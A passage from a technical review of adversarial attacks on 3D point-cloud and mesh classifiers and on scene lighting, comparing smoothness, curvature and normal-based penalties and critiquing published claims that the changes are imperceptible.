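MeshAdv's penalty is zero when the whole object shifts, because every vertex moves by the same amount. Mariani and colleagues used a related measure that is also zero for such movements, and found that their attack sometimes fooled the classifier just by moving the object through space. They added a penalty to keep its centre in place. MeshAdv's penalty is above zero when the object turns, even though its shape stays the same. With a spacing of 0.01, a quarter turn gives a squared difference of 0.0002 for edges at right angles to the axis, twice the average for the shortest wave.

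The score also depends on how finely the mesh divides the surface. If the vertices are half as far apart, neighbours move more nearly together. For long waves, the average per edge then falls about fourfold, and Mesh Attack's average per vertex falls about sixteenfold. But the finer mesh has four times as many vertices and edges, so MeshAdv's total stays roughly the same and Mesh Attack's falls fourfold.

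These details make published scores hard to interpret. Xiao and colleagues took objects from seven classes, each under 72 combinations of camera and lighting, and tried to make two image classifiers mistake them for each of the other six classes. The attacks succeeded in at least 99.8% of cases, with an average "distance" of 0.00018 for one classifier and 0.00012 for the other. If 0.00018 is an average per pair of neighbouring points, the movements of neighbours typically differed by 0.013, on objects 2 units across. If it is a total over 10,000 pairs, as the printed formula suggests, the movements typically differed by only 0.00013.

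The penalty discouraged high scores but didn't cap them, so the attack could accept higher scores for harder targets. Against the first classifier, the score for the hardest target class was 3.6 times the score for the easiest, and the attack still succeeded every time. Most of the movement was near the camera in sharply curved places such as edges, where small movements change the shading a lot. Participants still recognised the objects in 99% of trials, so the changes at least preserved the objects' labels.

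### Stray vertices and edge length

Zhang and colleagues first tried to constrain their attack with Chamfer distance alone. The altered meshes passed through themselves, and some vertices ended up far from the surface. Chamfer distance does not depend on which points are connected, so a surface can fold through itself while every point sampled from it stays close to the original. Such a mesh is hard to print, and a filter can easily remove points sampled around a stray vertex.

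The penalty on distance from the neighbours' centre helps but does not prevent stretching. If a flat sheet stretches evenly, every vertex stays at the centre of its neighbours, however long the edges become. *Pixel2Mesh* therefore adds an edge-length penalty, the sum of the squared lengths of all the edges:

$$\sum_{p}\sum_{k \in N(p)} \|p-k\|_2^2$$

A vertex that moves far from its neighbours stretches the edges connected to it, so this sum rises sharply. Removing the term from *Pixel2Mesh* lowered the average Chamfer distance to the true shape from 0.591 to 0.552, the best of the versions tested, yet the paper describes the resulting mesh as the worst. In *Learning joint reconstruction of hands and manipulated objects* (2019), an edge-length penalty raised the Chamfer error by 22% but made the mesh look much better. The researchers judged appearance by eye in both cases, but the disagreement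 with Chamfer distance was clear enough that both papers mention it.

The sum of squared lengths is smallest when the whole mesh collapses to a point, so it too needs another term to hold the shape. Mariani and colleagues avoid this by comparing each distance with its original value:

$$\sum_i \sum_{j} \big(\|x_i-x_j\| - \|x'_i-x'_j\|\big)^2$$

where $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the positions of a vertex before and after the attack, and $j$ runs over the vertices within three edges of it. Moving or turning the object leaves this at zero. Slow bending is again cheap. The wave of length 0.04 lengthens the edges that cross it by roughly 40%, and the wave of length 1 lengthens them by 0.1%.

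Mesh Attack also has a term called "edge length", but its printed formula, $(\cos\theta + 1)^2$, contains no lengths. Here $\theta$ is the angle between two triangles that share an edge, and the term is zero when they lie flat. *Convolutional Generation of Textured 3D Meshes* (2020) uses an equivalent term with the more accurate name "flat" loss. The term discourages stray vertices, since the triangles around a spike meet at sharp angles, but it doesn't penalise uniform stretching. Like Mesh Attack's other smoothness term, it penalises sharp edges that the original object already had.

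An attack may use smoothness penalties for reasons other than making a change hard to notice. *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* (2024) combines Laplacian, edge-length and other penalties to shape a mesh whose shadow gives the outline of a sticker, because a smoother outline is easier to manufacture.

### What Mesh Attack achieved

Many of Tsai and colleagues' examples stopped fooling the classifier once a surface was rebuilt from the altered points. Zhang and colleagues avoid this step by moving the vertices of a mesh from the start. At each iteration they sample points from the mesh's triangles, calculate how moving each point would affect the classifier, and pass that information back to the vertices of the point's triangle. They minimise a weighted sum of the classifier term and the three penalties, and let no vertex move further than 0.1.

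After the objects were rebuilt and resampled, the attack by Tsai and colleagues made PointNet give a chosen wrong answer for 15% of them, and the curvature-based attack for 20%. Mesh Attack, which needs no rebuilding, succeeded for 90%. It also reached 98% against PointNet++ and 59% against DGCNN, while neither of the other attacks exceeded 12% against either model. Zhang and colleagues took the figures for the other two attacks from an earlier paper rather than rerunning them, but the gap is too large for small differences in set-up to explain. They printed and scanned 15 of their successful objects, and 12 still fooled PointNet.

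Smooth changes also survive the outlier filter. With the filter in place, PointNet classified 77% of objects correctly under Tsai and colleagues' attack, but only 6% under Mesh Attack. Mesh Attack's points come from a continuous surface, so the filter has few isolated ones to remove.

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on 250 objects, removing one of its three penalties at a time. With all three, the attack succeeded 85% of the time. Removing the Chamfer term raised the rate to 97%, as expected when an attacker has more freedom, but removing the Laplacian term lowered it to 75%. The Laplacian penalty therefore seems to have helped the attack succeed as well as improving its appearance, perhaps because broad changes survive resampling of the surface better than jagged ones. If so, keeping the smoothness score low for stealth does not always make an attack less successful.

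The success rate also depended on the number of triangles. It was 87% with 500 triangles, 96% with 2,000, 85% with 8,000 and 47% with 32,000. The finest meshes also had unexpected deformations. Zhang and colleagues used the same penalty weights for every mesh, although the Laplacian total for a given long wave shrinks as the mesh gets finer. That may have contributed to the deformations, but it does not explain why the attack failed more often.

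Their argument that the changes are hard to notice is weak. They claim that very small changes are inconspicuous by comparing the altered objects to everyday things that have become slightly worn. However, the attack worked only 5.5% of the time when each vertex could move at most 0.02, and it needed a limit of 0.06 to pass 50%. They warn that if the limit is too large, most of the altered objects have flying vertices. They did not show the objects to any participants, and they end by noting that the field has no measure of how similar two 3D objects look to people.

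### Allowing only long waves

Mariani and colleagues rule out short waves instead of penalizing them. They build every deformation from a fixed set of patterns that vary slowly across the surface. For a straight string, these patterns would be long sine waves. For a curved surface, they are computed from the mesh in three steps.

First, a matrix $W$ records how strongly neighbouring vertices are linked. For an edge between vertices $i$ and $j$, the entry is $-(\cot\alpha + \cot\beta)/2$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles opposite that edge in the two triangles beside it. The entries on the diagonal make each row add up to zero. Next, a matrix $A$ gives each vertex a third of the area of the triangles around it. Finally, a computer solves

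$$W\phi = \lambda A\phi$$

Each solution $\phi$, called an eigenfunction, is a pattern that assigns one number to each vertex. The faster the pattern varies across the surface, the larger its eigenvalue $\lambda$. The first pattern is constant, with an eigenvalue of zero, and corresponds to moving the whole object. Because the matrices include angles and areas, the patterns depend much less than the simple neighbour penalties on how finely the mesh divides the surface. Mariani and colleagues obtained similar deformations of one human figure whether its mesh had 7,000 vertices or 500.

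They keep the first 40 patterns. A deformation needs one coefficient per pattern for each of the three directions in space, so 120 numbers describe it, however many vertices the mesh has. On a sphere of radius 1, the finest of these patterns fits six waves around the equator, each about 1.05 long, so a ripple of length 0.04 is impossible rather than just penalised.

Choosing 40 was a compromise. In one example, ten patterns were too few to fool the classifier, while 50 and 100 succeeded but distorted the figure's head and lengthened its fingers. Restricting the patterns does not limit the deformation's size, so the attack also needs a measure of size. Mariani and colleagues penalise changes in the distances between nearby vertices when they are aiming for a particular wrong answer. When any wrong answer will do, they cap each vertex's movement at three times the typical edge length.

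They tested the attack on scans of people classified by pose, faces classified by identity, and animals classified by family. The table compares it with Carlini and Wagner's method, which moves each vertex freely, on attacks meant to produce a chosen wrong answer. Curvature distortion is the average change in how strongly the surface bends at each vertex.

| | Success rate, free / restricted | L2 distance, free / restricted | Curvature distortion, free / restricted |
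|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% / 100% | 0.043 / 0.062 | 21.6 / 3.1 |
| Faces | 89% / 94% | 0.0031 / 0.0085 | 10.0 / 3.3 |
| Animals | 100% / 100% | 0.015 / 0.036 | 5.1 / 2.5 |

The restricted attack moved the vertices further in all three cases but bent the surface much less, and it succeeded at least as often. But when any wrong answer counted as a success, the restriction lowered the success rate on the scans of people from 100% with free movement to 89%.

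Mariani and colleagues describe the deformations as natural-looking, based on their own pictures and the curvature figures. They ran no experiment with participants. The curvature figures are not very independent evidence, since removing short waves almost always reduces changes in curvature. They ask readers to look at each altered shape without the original beside it, so their claim is that the change is inconspicuous rather than imperceptible. That claim is plausible for people and animals, because their bodies bend anyway and an observer may take the change for a slightly different pose or build.

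Smooth deformations can still look unnatural. Mariani and colleagues show two that do, and they say the method does not suit rigid objects, which people do not expect to bend. After they retrained the animal classifier on altered shapes, the attack still succeeded 88% of the time, but the average L2 distance doubled and the curvature distortion rose from 2.5 to 6.2. They describe the deformations after retraining as much more noticeable. The same 40 patterns therefore allowed both subtle and obvious changes, depending on how hard the classifier was to fool.

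Later attacks on meshes also use frequency. *SAGA Spectral Adversarial Geometric Attack on 3D Meshes* (Stolik, 2023) uses low-frequency changes to attack networks that reconstruct shapes, and *TPAM* adjusts its attack strength according to the local frequency of the surface.

### One change for many shapes

An attacker may want a single perturbation that works on many objects. This is simple with pictures, because the attacker can add the same noise to any photograph of the right size. But a list of vertex movements made for one horse is useless for another whose vertices are in a different order, and it may fail even for the same horse in a new pose.

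*Universal Spectral Adversarial Attacks for Deformable Shapes* (Rampini, Pestarini and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by changing the eigenvalues instead. A shape's eigenvalues are like the notes that a drum of that shape would play. They do not depend on the shape's position or orientation, and they stay the same when it changes pose without stretching. The method takes the first 60 eigenvalues of each shape and searches for one list of 60 percentage changes that works for a whole group of shapes. At the same time, it searches for a smooth deformation of each shape, built from 20 patterns, that produces those changes and fools the classifier.

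With groups of 15 shapes, the attack succeeded on 92% to 100% of the faces and animals, depending on the classifier. To attack a new face, the researchers changed its eigenvalues by the same percentages and searched for a smooth deformation that matched the new values, without consulting the classifier again. This fooled PointNet 81% of the time and a classifier designed for meshes 49% of the time. They could not find one list of percentages that worked for both faces and animals.

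When Rampini and colleagues increased the number of patterns from 15 to 30 in attacks on animals, the success rate rose from 87% to 98%. The average L2 distance fell from 0.083 to 0.070, which suggests a subtler attack, but the curvature distortion nearly doubled, from 1.12 to 2.16. They trust the curvature figure, arguing that people find a small local distortion more disturbing than a broad one. They did not test this with participants, so the result does not show which measure better matches what people notice.

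## Normals and curvature: whether the surface bends differently

Rampini and colleagues preferred measuring how much a surface bends to measuring how far it moves, and shading gives one reason to do so. The brightness of a matt surface depends on the angle between its normal and the light, so a ripple that tilts the surface shows up even if it barely moves the surface.

Suppose an attacker presses a ripple into the matt panel from the earlier example, with the lamp again at 45 degrees. If the ripple rises $a$ above its midline and repeats every $w$, its steepest slope is $2\pi a/w$, and the normal there tilts by

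$$\theta = \arctan\!\Big(\frac{2\pi a}{w}\Big)$$

The table compares two ripples with a height of 0.002.

| | Wavelength 0.02 | Wavelength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest any point moves | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Largest tilt of the normal | 32° | 1.4° |
| Pixel values (0.50 when flat) | 0.16 to 0.69 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| Radius of the tightest bend | 0.005 | 3.2 |

If the object is 2 units across and 30 centimetres wide in real life, both ripples are 0.3 millimetres high. The short one repeats every 3 millimetres and covers the panel in strong stripes, while the long one repeats every 7.5 centimetres and changes the brightness by about 2.5%. A limit on how far points may move allows both or neither. Tightening the limit doesn't help much, because a ripple a tenth as high and a tenth as long tilts the normals as far. The smaller ripple is harder to see only if its stripes are too fine for the viewer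 to make out.

A limit on the change in normals does limit the shading. If $\mathbf{n}$ and $\mathbf{n}'$ are the old and new normals and $\boldsymbol{\ell}$ is the direction of a distant lamp, then

$$|\mathbf{n}'\cdot\boldsymbol{\ell} - \mathbf{n}\cdot\boldsymbol{\ell}| \le \|\mathbf{n}'-\mathbf{n}\|_2$$

wherever the lamp stands. This covers only matt shading. A change can also move a shadow, a glossy highlight or the object's outline.

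MeshAdv's smoothness penalty already comes close to measuring the tilt of the normals. For gentle ripples, it is proportional to the average squared slope, but unlike tilt, it also depends on vertex spacing.

### Two meanings of normal consistency

Researchers use the name "normal consistency" for two different penalties. One compares each normal with its original direction. Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Topo-ADV*, apply it to point clouds, and *TPAM* applies it to the triangles of a mesh:

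$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \|\mathbf{n}'_i - \mathbf{n}_i\|_2^2$$

For a normal that turns by an angle $\theta$, the squared difference is $2 - 2\cos\theta$. Its average is about 0.16 for the short ripple and 0.0003 for the long one, a ratio of roughly 500.

The other penalty ignores the original mesh and compares the normals of neighbouring triangles in the finished one. Mesh Attack's misnamed "edge length" term works this way. As with the two Laplacian penalties, only the version that uses the original avoids penalising sharp edges that were already there. But that version also increases when the object rotates without changing shape, which doesn't affect the difference between neighbours.

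Neither penalty measures how far the surface moves. The sphere that swelled by 1% has the same normals as before, and pushing a flat panel inward changes the normals only around its rim. Both papers therefore combine the change in normals with other terms.

The relative weights of the terms matter. Nampoothiry and colleagues add Chamfer distance, normals, curvature and Laplacian smoothness with equal weights. On the rough sphere, where each of the 1,024 points moved 0.01 inward or outward at random, their Chamfer term is 0.02, the same as for the swollen sphere. The normal term adds only about 0.002 if each normal is computed from 16 neighbours. The rough sphere's total is therefore only slightly higher than the swollen sphere's, although its surface looks very different.

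### How to find a normal

On a mesh, the cross product of two sides of a triangle gives its normal. The result is exact for that triangle, but the same small movement of a corner tilts a small triangle more than a large one. Raising one corner of an equilateral triangle by 0.002 tilts it by 1.3 degrees if its sides are 0.1 long and by 13 degrees if they are 0.01 long. TPAM's average also gives every triangle equal weight, so two large triangles that make up a table top count the same as two tiny ones on a screw.

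A point cloud has no triangles, so researchers have to estimate its normals. The usual method takes the $k$ nearest neighbours of a point $p$ and computes

$$C = \sum_{q \,\in\, \text{kNN}(p)} (q-p)(q-p)^{\mathsf T}$$

A 3 by 3 matrix describes how far a point's neighbours spread in each direction. On a nearly flat patch, they spread widely along the surface and very little perpendicular to it. The estimated normal is the direction of least spread, which is the matrix's eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

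The estimated normal depends on $k$. On a sphere of radius 1 with 1,024 points, the nearest 16 neighbours cover a patch about 0.5 across. A ripple of wavelength 0.02 repeats 25 times across that patch, so it barely affects the estimated normal, even though the true normal swings by 32 degrees in each direction. The points are also too far apart to resolve the ripple, which would look like random noise in their positions.

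Using fewer neighbours captures finer detail but makes the estimated normal more sensitive to noise. If points at the same density lie on a flat panel and their heights vary randomly by about 0.01, the estimated normal is typically off by about 2 degrees with 16 neighbours. With 64 neighbours the error falls to about half a degree, but the patch is 1 unit across, half the width of the object. Near the edge of a box, a patch of any size includes points from both faces, so the estimated normal points between the two faces' normals.

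The method also finds only the line along which the normal lies, so the normal could point into or out of the object. If the sign flips between the original and the altered cloud, the squared difference jumps to 4, its maximum, although the surface may hardly have changed. Measuring the change in normals on a point cloud therefore requires a rule to keep the signs consistent.

### GeoA3 and the case against spikes

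*Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* introduces GeoA3, the curvature-based attack that appeared in several earlier comparisons, and argues that people see images and shapes differently. In a photograph, the strong patterns of the original picture hide faint noise. People judge shape from motion, texture, shading and outlines, but a point cloud has no texture or shading, so viewers rely mainly on depth and outline. A stray point makes the outline look spiky and draws attention.

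They cite relevant studies in which outlines were the most important cue to shape, and other cues improved people's judgements only slightly. They also cite an experiment in which visitors to an art gallery preferred gently curved shapes to pointed ones, but a preference for curves doesn't show that people notice points quickly. Once someone prints the object, shading returns and the viewer no longer has to rely on the outline.

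GeoA3 computes its curvature term in four steps. For each altered point $p'$, it finds the nearest original point $p$ and looks up the normal $\mathbf{n}_p$ there. It then finds the 16 nearest neighbours of each point in its own cloud. For the original point, it computes

$$\kappa(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \,\in\, \text{kNN}(p)} \left|\frac{q-p}{\|q-p\|_2}\cdot \mathbf{n}_p\right|$$

and it does the same for $p'$, reusing the original normal to save time. Finally, it squares the difference between the two values and averages over the cloud.

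On a flat patch the direction to every neighbour is at right angles to the normal, so $\kappa$ is zero. On the sphere of radius 1 the neighbours fall away slightly on all sides, and $\kappa$ is about 0.08. It rises to nearly 0.9 at the tip of a spike, because almost all the neighbours lie below. On a smooth surface $\kappa$ also grows with the distance to the neighbours, so it isn't strictly a curvature. When the designers doubled or quadrupled the number of points, they raised $k$ to 32 or 64, which kept the patches about the same size.

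The attack penalises changes in $\kappa$ from its original value, so a sharp edge adds no penalty if it stays equally sharp. Pixel2Mesh instead minimises a similar quantity directly.

GeoA3 adds this term to a two-way squared Chamfer distance and a tenth of a one-way squared Hausdorff distance. The table shows each term's contribution for the three altered spheres: the spike of 0.3, the swelling of 0.01 and the random roughness of 0.01.

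| | Spike | Swelling | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamfer | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Hausdorff × 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Curvature | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.003 |

Only the curvature term separates the rough sphere from the swollen one. The Hausdorff term does most of the work against the spike.

The PointNet experiments fit this pattern. Every version of the attack succeeded 100% of the time until a filter removed the most isolated points.

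| | Success after removing 1% of points | Success after removing 10% | Irregularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 83% | 32% | 0.097 |
| Without Chamfer | 82% | 30% | 0.102 |
| Without Hausdorff | 25% | 7% | 0.159 |
| Without curvature | 54% | 6% | 0.106 |

To measure irregularity, the researchers fit a plane to each point's neighbourhood, average the neighbours' distances from it, and report the highest average in the cloud. Removing the curvature term raised this maximum by 9%, while removing the Hausdorff term raised it by 64%. The curvature term made more difference when the filter removed many points. The researchers explain that the term spreads the perturbation more evenly, so the attack depends less on a few outliers.

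The attack by Xiang and colleagues scored 0.177 on irregularity and the one by Tsai and colleagues 0.160, so GeoA3's worst point is much less conspicuous than theirs. However, the measure does not compare the result with the original, so a model with sharp corners may score high before any attack. It also describes a single point, so it provides little information about roughness elsewhere. Participants usually judged GeoA3's objects closer to the original than those from Xiang and colleagues' attack, but that comparison tested all three terms together.

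As a side effect of reusing the original normal, the term penalises small tilts much more on flat surfaces than on curved ones. If a flat patch tilts by 3 degrees without bending, its neighbours no longer lie at right angles to the old normal, and $\kappa$ rises from 0 to about 0.03. On the sphere, the same tilt brings some neighbours closer to the old normal and takes others further away, so the average hardly changes. This difference may be useful if people do notice changes more easily on flat surfaces.

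### Gaussian curvature

*Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Miao, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defines curvature more strictly, as Gaussian curvature. At any point, a smooth surface bends most in one direction and least in another. Gaussian curvature is the product of the curvatures in these two directions, so it is positive on a dome, negative on a saddle, and zero wherever the surface is straight in one of them.

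On a mesh, they calculate it from the angles that meet at a vertex:

$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i}{A(v)}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the angle of each triangle at the vertex and $A(v)$ is the area around it. On a flat sheet the angles add up to 360 degrees and $K$ is zero. At the corner of a cube they add up to 270 degrees, so $K$ is positive, and around a saddle they add up to more than 360 degrees, so $K$ is negative.

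Miao and colleagues' $\epsilon$-isometric attack penalises the average squared change in $K$. It also includes the penalties on distance from the neighbours' centre and on edge length, mainly to stop the mesh passing through itself. Miao and colleagues also use the attack to make objects that they print and scan. They compare it with three earlier attacks, including Tsai and colleagues', which they call KNN.

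| | PointNet: success | Chamfer | Curvature change | PointNet++: success | Chamfer | Curvature change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 15% | 0.0034 | 0.0096 | 6% | 0.0027 | 0.0122 |
| GeoA3 | 20% | 0.0066 | 0.0037 | 11% | 0.0192 | 0.0031 |
| Mesh Attack | 88% | 0.0054 | 0.0048 | 95% | 0.0045 | 0.0046 |
| ε-isometric | 98% | 0.0031 | 0.0004 | 99.6% | 0.0040 | 0.0004 |

Against DGCNN, the $\epsilon$-isometric attack succeeded 84% of the time and Mesh Attack 67%. The $\epsilon$-isometric attack again changed curvature much less (0.0009 against 0.0055).

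Which of the older attacks seems subtler depends on the measure. On PointNet, GeoA3 changes the curvature less than half as much as KNN but has almost twice the Chamfer distance. On PointNet++, its Chamfer distance is seven times KNN's.

The $\epsilon$-isometric attack has by far the lowest curvature change, but that is the quantity it minimises. Its Chamfer distance, which it doesn't optimise, is slightly lower than KNN's on PointNet and higher on PointNet++, though it succeeds far more often than KNN on both.

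Like Zhang and colleagues, Miao and colleagues appear to have copied the success rates for KNN and GeoA3 instead of rerunning the attacks, since the figures match the GeoA3 paper's to two decimal places. The distances probably come from a separate run, so they may not describe the same objects as the success rates. The curvature figures also depend on scale. Doubling an object's size divides its Gaussian curvature by four and the squared change by sixteen, so 0.0004 means little without knowing how big the objects were.

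### What the theorem guarantees

Miao and colleagues chose Gaussian curvature because of a theorem about lengths. Two surfaces are isometric if one can be matched to the other so that every curve drawn on the first has the same length on the second. They loosen this to allow small differences. A smooth one-to-one map between surfaces is $\epsilon$-isometric if there is a constant $n$ such that every short curve, of length $s$, turns into one of length $\tilde{s}$ with

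$$(1-n\epsilon)\,s < \tilde{s} < (1+n\epsilon)\,s$$

Their theorem states that if the Gaussian curvature changes by less than $\epsilon$ at every point, the surfaces are $\epsilon$-isometric, which would mean that lengths on the surface stay nearly the same.

Doubling every length in a flat patch leaves its curvature at zero, so the patch meets the theorem's condition for any positive $\epsilon$ despite the change in size.

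The definition can still allow this, because it doesn't fix $n$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, choosing $n = 101$ lets a curve grow to 2.01 times its original length. But if $n$ can be any size, the definition excludes almost nothing. Any smooth one-to-one map with a smooth inverse between two closed surfaces stretches lengths by a limited factor, and a large enough $n$ will always cover it. A sphere and a badly dented sphere are therefore $\epsilon$-isometric in this sense for every $\epsilon$, whatever their curvatures. If $n$ is fixed in advance, the definition excludes more, but the doubled patch is then a counterexample to the theorem.

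The proof goes wrong in how it matches the surfaces. It describes each point near a centre by its distance $\rho$ along the surface and its direction $\theta$. If the curvature is a constant $K$ above zero, a short step on the surface has length $ds$, where

$$ds^2 = d\rho^2 + \frac{\sin^2(\sqrt{K}\rho)}{K}\,d\theta^2$$

Miao and colleagues treat the curvature as constant near each point, approximate the sine with the first terms of a series, and show that a change in $K$ of less than $\epsilon$ changes $ds^2$ very little. Their proof compares points at the same distance and in the same direction from the centre of each surface, but the attack matches each vertex with its own moved copy. When a flat patch doubles in size, each copy is twice as far from the centre as the original vertex, so the proof compares the wrong pairs of points.

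More narrowly, if two surfaces have similar curvature near a point, small patches of them can still be matched so that lengths nearly agree. The difference is roughly $\epsilon\rho^2/6$ of the length, or 0.02% when $\epsilon$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1. But a small enough patch of any smooth surface is almost flat, so this agreement is only weak evidence that a whole object has kept its shape, and it doesn't measure how far the attack stretched the object's edges.

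Even an exact isometry can be obvious. Rolling a sheet of paper into a cylinder preserves every length on it and leaves its Gaussian curvature at zero, because the cylinder is still straight along its axis. But anyone can tell the cylinder from the flat sheet. If the short ripple from the first table runs in one direction across the panel, like the ridges in corrugated iron, it tilts the normals by 32 degrees without changing the Gaussian curvature. If the vertices only move up and down, the ripple stretches the surface by about 9% across the ridges, so the edge-length penalty may discourage it, but the curvature penalty won't.

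These extra penalties seem to matter in practice. When Miao and colleagues reduced the Laplacian weight, the objects became uneven in places, and when they reduced the edge-length weight, large areas of the mesh passed through themselves. Some of the attack's smooth appearance therefore comes from terms that the theorem doesn't cover.

They also tried replacing Gaussian curvature with mean curvature, the average of the two bends. The results look less natural in their pictures, which they attribute to the lack of a theorem for mean curvature. But the theorem for Gaussian curvature gives no useful guarantee for their attack, so the lack of one for mean curvature can't explain the difference. One advantage of mean curvature is that it changes when a sheet becomes a cylinder or a corrugated panel.

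### Hiding changes where the surface is already complex

Matching the original curvature everywhere leaves the attacker little room to change the shape. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) lists other ways to make changes hard to notice, including moving points along the surface or its normals, spacing them evenly and preserving symmetry. Some researchers instead make the change where the surface is already bumpy, on the theory that people are less likely to notice a new bump there.

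HiT-ADV, a 2024 attack by Lou, Jia and colleagues, in *Hide in Thicket*, follows this approach. It borrows $\kappa$ from GeoA3 and measures how much it varies among a point's neighbours:

$$S(p) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{q \,\in\, \text{kNN}(p)} \big(\kappa(q)-\mu\big)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of $\kappa$ over those neighbours. A flat panel scores zero, and so does an evenly sampled sphere, because it bends by the same amount everywhere. A crumpled surface scores high.

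The attack adds this to a second score, which measures how much each point contributes to the correct classification. It divides the object into regions, finds the highest-scoring point in each, and keeps the best of these as centres. Each centre $c_i$ gets a movement $\delta_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and every point on the object then moves by a weighted average of the centres' movements:

$$\Delta p = \frac{\sum_i \delta_i\, g_i(p)}{\sum_i g_i(p)}, \qquad g_i(p) = e^{-\|c_i-p\|^2/2\sigma_i^2}$$

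Neighbouring points have similar weights, so they move together and don't become isolated outliers. One penalty favours small movements and large widths, and another is a Chamfer distance. A third, the hiding term, favours narrow widths at complex centres and wide ones at smooth centres.

As printed, the formula doesn't confine the change to the complex regions. The weights always add up to one, so a point far from every centre still moves. With a single centre, the whole object would shift without bending. If there are several, the surface bends where one centre's influence gives way to another's, which could be in the middle of a smooth panel.

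Lou and colleagues' premise, which they describe as an intuition, is that people know a smooth area should be smooth but have no exact idea of what a complex area should look like. Their main numerical evidence is a score that compares $S$ before and after the attack to measure how much the local variation in bending changed. HiT-ADV scored 0.47 on PointNet, or 0.88 without the hiding term, while GeoA3 scored 1.71. This result is not very independent, because the attack uses $S$ to choose its centres and widths. The score also doesn't test the premise, because an equal change in $S$ counts the same in a smooth area as in a complex one. *PWAVEP* nevertheless describes HiT-ADV's choice of regions as ensuring that the changes are imperceptible.

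Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *EIA*, similarly claim that human eyes tolerate changes at edges better than on flatter areas. Their attack finds places where the points' geometry or features change abruptly, concentrates the perturbation there and suppresses it elsewhere.

*TPAM* applies the idea to meshes. Its "perceptual" constraint has three terms that penalise changes in edge lengths, in triangle normals, and in each vertex's offset from the centre of its neighbours. The attack also sorts the vertices into eight regions by position and normal. It treats the regions with the most variation as complex and takes larger steps there.

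This variation includes the spread of positions as well as normals, so a region can count as complex just because it is large. A flat panel 1 unit wide has over four times the variation of a patch 0.2 units wide whose normals vary by about 7 degrees in each of two directions. In the paper's pictures, the high-variation regions mostly fall on detailed parts of the object, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

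The paper sets its main limit on distortion at 0.02 and calls this visually acceptable on the basis of a user study, but gives no details of the participants or what they saw. When it tests different combinations of the three terms, it reports the classifier's accuracy, which does not measure visibility. The paper finds that hiding the changes has a drawback under tight limits, where TPAM has no advantage over competing methods. It attributes this to small changes in complex regions having too little effect on the classifier.

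The premise is plausible and resembles visual masking, in which a busy pattern makes a fainter one harder to see. But it conflicts with part of the argument for GeoA3. If people judge shape mainly from outlines, changing edges is risky, because they often form the outline. The formulas also count both irregular surfaces and simple sharp edges as complex. Lou and colleagues' reasoning works well for hair or foliage, where people have no exact shape in mind. But the straight edge of a table also has a high $S$, because the surface bends sharply there and not at all on either side. People know exactly what that edge should look like, so even a slight wobble could stand out.

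## Limits on lighting parameters

An attacker who changes only the lighting moves no vertices, so Chamfer distance and the penalties on uneven movement and on changes in normals and curvature are all zero. Pixel norms don't help much either, as the example of the brighter lamp showed. Researchers who study lighting attacks therefore describe the light with a small set of parameters and restrict those instead.

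### Describing light with a few numbers

If every light source is far away, the light that reaches an object depends only on its direction. One can picture it as brightness painted on the inside of a huge sphere around the object. Spherical harmonics are a fixed set of patterns on that sphere, and a weighted sum of them approximates any lighting:

$$u(\omega) \approx c_1 Y_1(\omega) + c_2 Y_2(\omega) + \dots + c_N Y_N(\omega)$$

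Here $u(\omega)$ is the light from direction $\omega$, each $Y_k$ is a pattern, and the coefficient $c_k$ is its weight. The patterns are grouped into orders. Order 0 has one pattern, which has the same value in every direction. The three patterns of order 1 are brightest on one side and darkest on the opposite side. Patterns of higher order alternate between bright and dark in smaller patches. Order $l$ has $2l+1$ patterns, so orders 0 to 6 have 49 in total.

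The Preetham skylight model describes daylight with only three numbers: the cloudiness of the air, the height of the sun and the sun's compass direction. A formula turns them into the 49 coefficients. Attacks on photographs often use a few lamps instead, each with a position, a brightness and a spread.

The choice of lighting parameters restricts the attacker even before any limits are placed on their values. For example, a combination of 49 patterns is too coarse to represent a spotlight with a sharp edge, and the sky model cannot produce a second sun.

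### A norm-ball around the light

Liu and colleagues introduced the parametric norm-ball in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, an L-p ball around the parameters of a scene instead of its pixels. They started from real-world lighting, with 49 coefficients for each of the three colour channels, and adjusted the coefficients step by step to make an image classifier err. One altered light made it label a T-shirt a miniskirt. They could also cause errors by adjusting only the three sky parameters, but this was harder because there were so few numbers to adjust.

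The comparison of these attacks with chance used two L∞ limits. No lighting coefficient could change by more than 0.1, and no point on a surface could move by more than 0.002 along any axis. Within these limits, 10,000 adversarial lights and 10,000 adversarial shapes fooled the classifier more often than random changes did. This shows that the search works, but not whether people notice changes of that size.

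The lights also fooled the classifier from new camera positions more often than the shapes did. A light that Liu and colleagues optimised for five views of an object fooled the classifier in 64% of 500 views, compared with 4% for a shape. Both kinds of attack also fooled other classifiers. Lights designed for one network fooled four others between 44% and 81% of the time.

The best evidence that the lights resemble real ones comes from a training experiment. Liu and colleagues photographed oranges in a laboratory while a projector lit them with different patterns. A classifier trained on ordinary pictures recognised the oranges in 5% of 500 photographs. Adding 100 images rendered under random lighting to the training data raised the recognition rate to 40%, and using adversarial lighting instead raised it to 66%. The rendered lights therefore shared something with light from a real projector,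 though a laboratory projector can produce light that nobody would meet outdoors.

### Realistic rather than invisible

Xiao and colleagues objected that these lighting changes are visible, and described their own shape changes as almost unnoticeable. They added that changing the lighting is less realistic in open environments.

The first objection is correct, but it doesn't refute the main claim in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, which is that large changes in lighting can leave a picture looking realistic. In the terms used earlier, the paper's argument supports calling the changes inconspicuous, not imperceptible. Liu and colleagues do once call them "subtle", which makes the two ideas easy to confuse.

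The second objection depends on the setting. An attacker can't change the sun's position but can bring a lamp or projector, and indoors may only need to turn the existing lights on or off.

### What a limit of 0.1 allows

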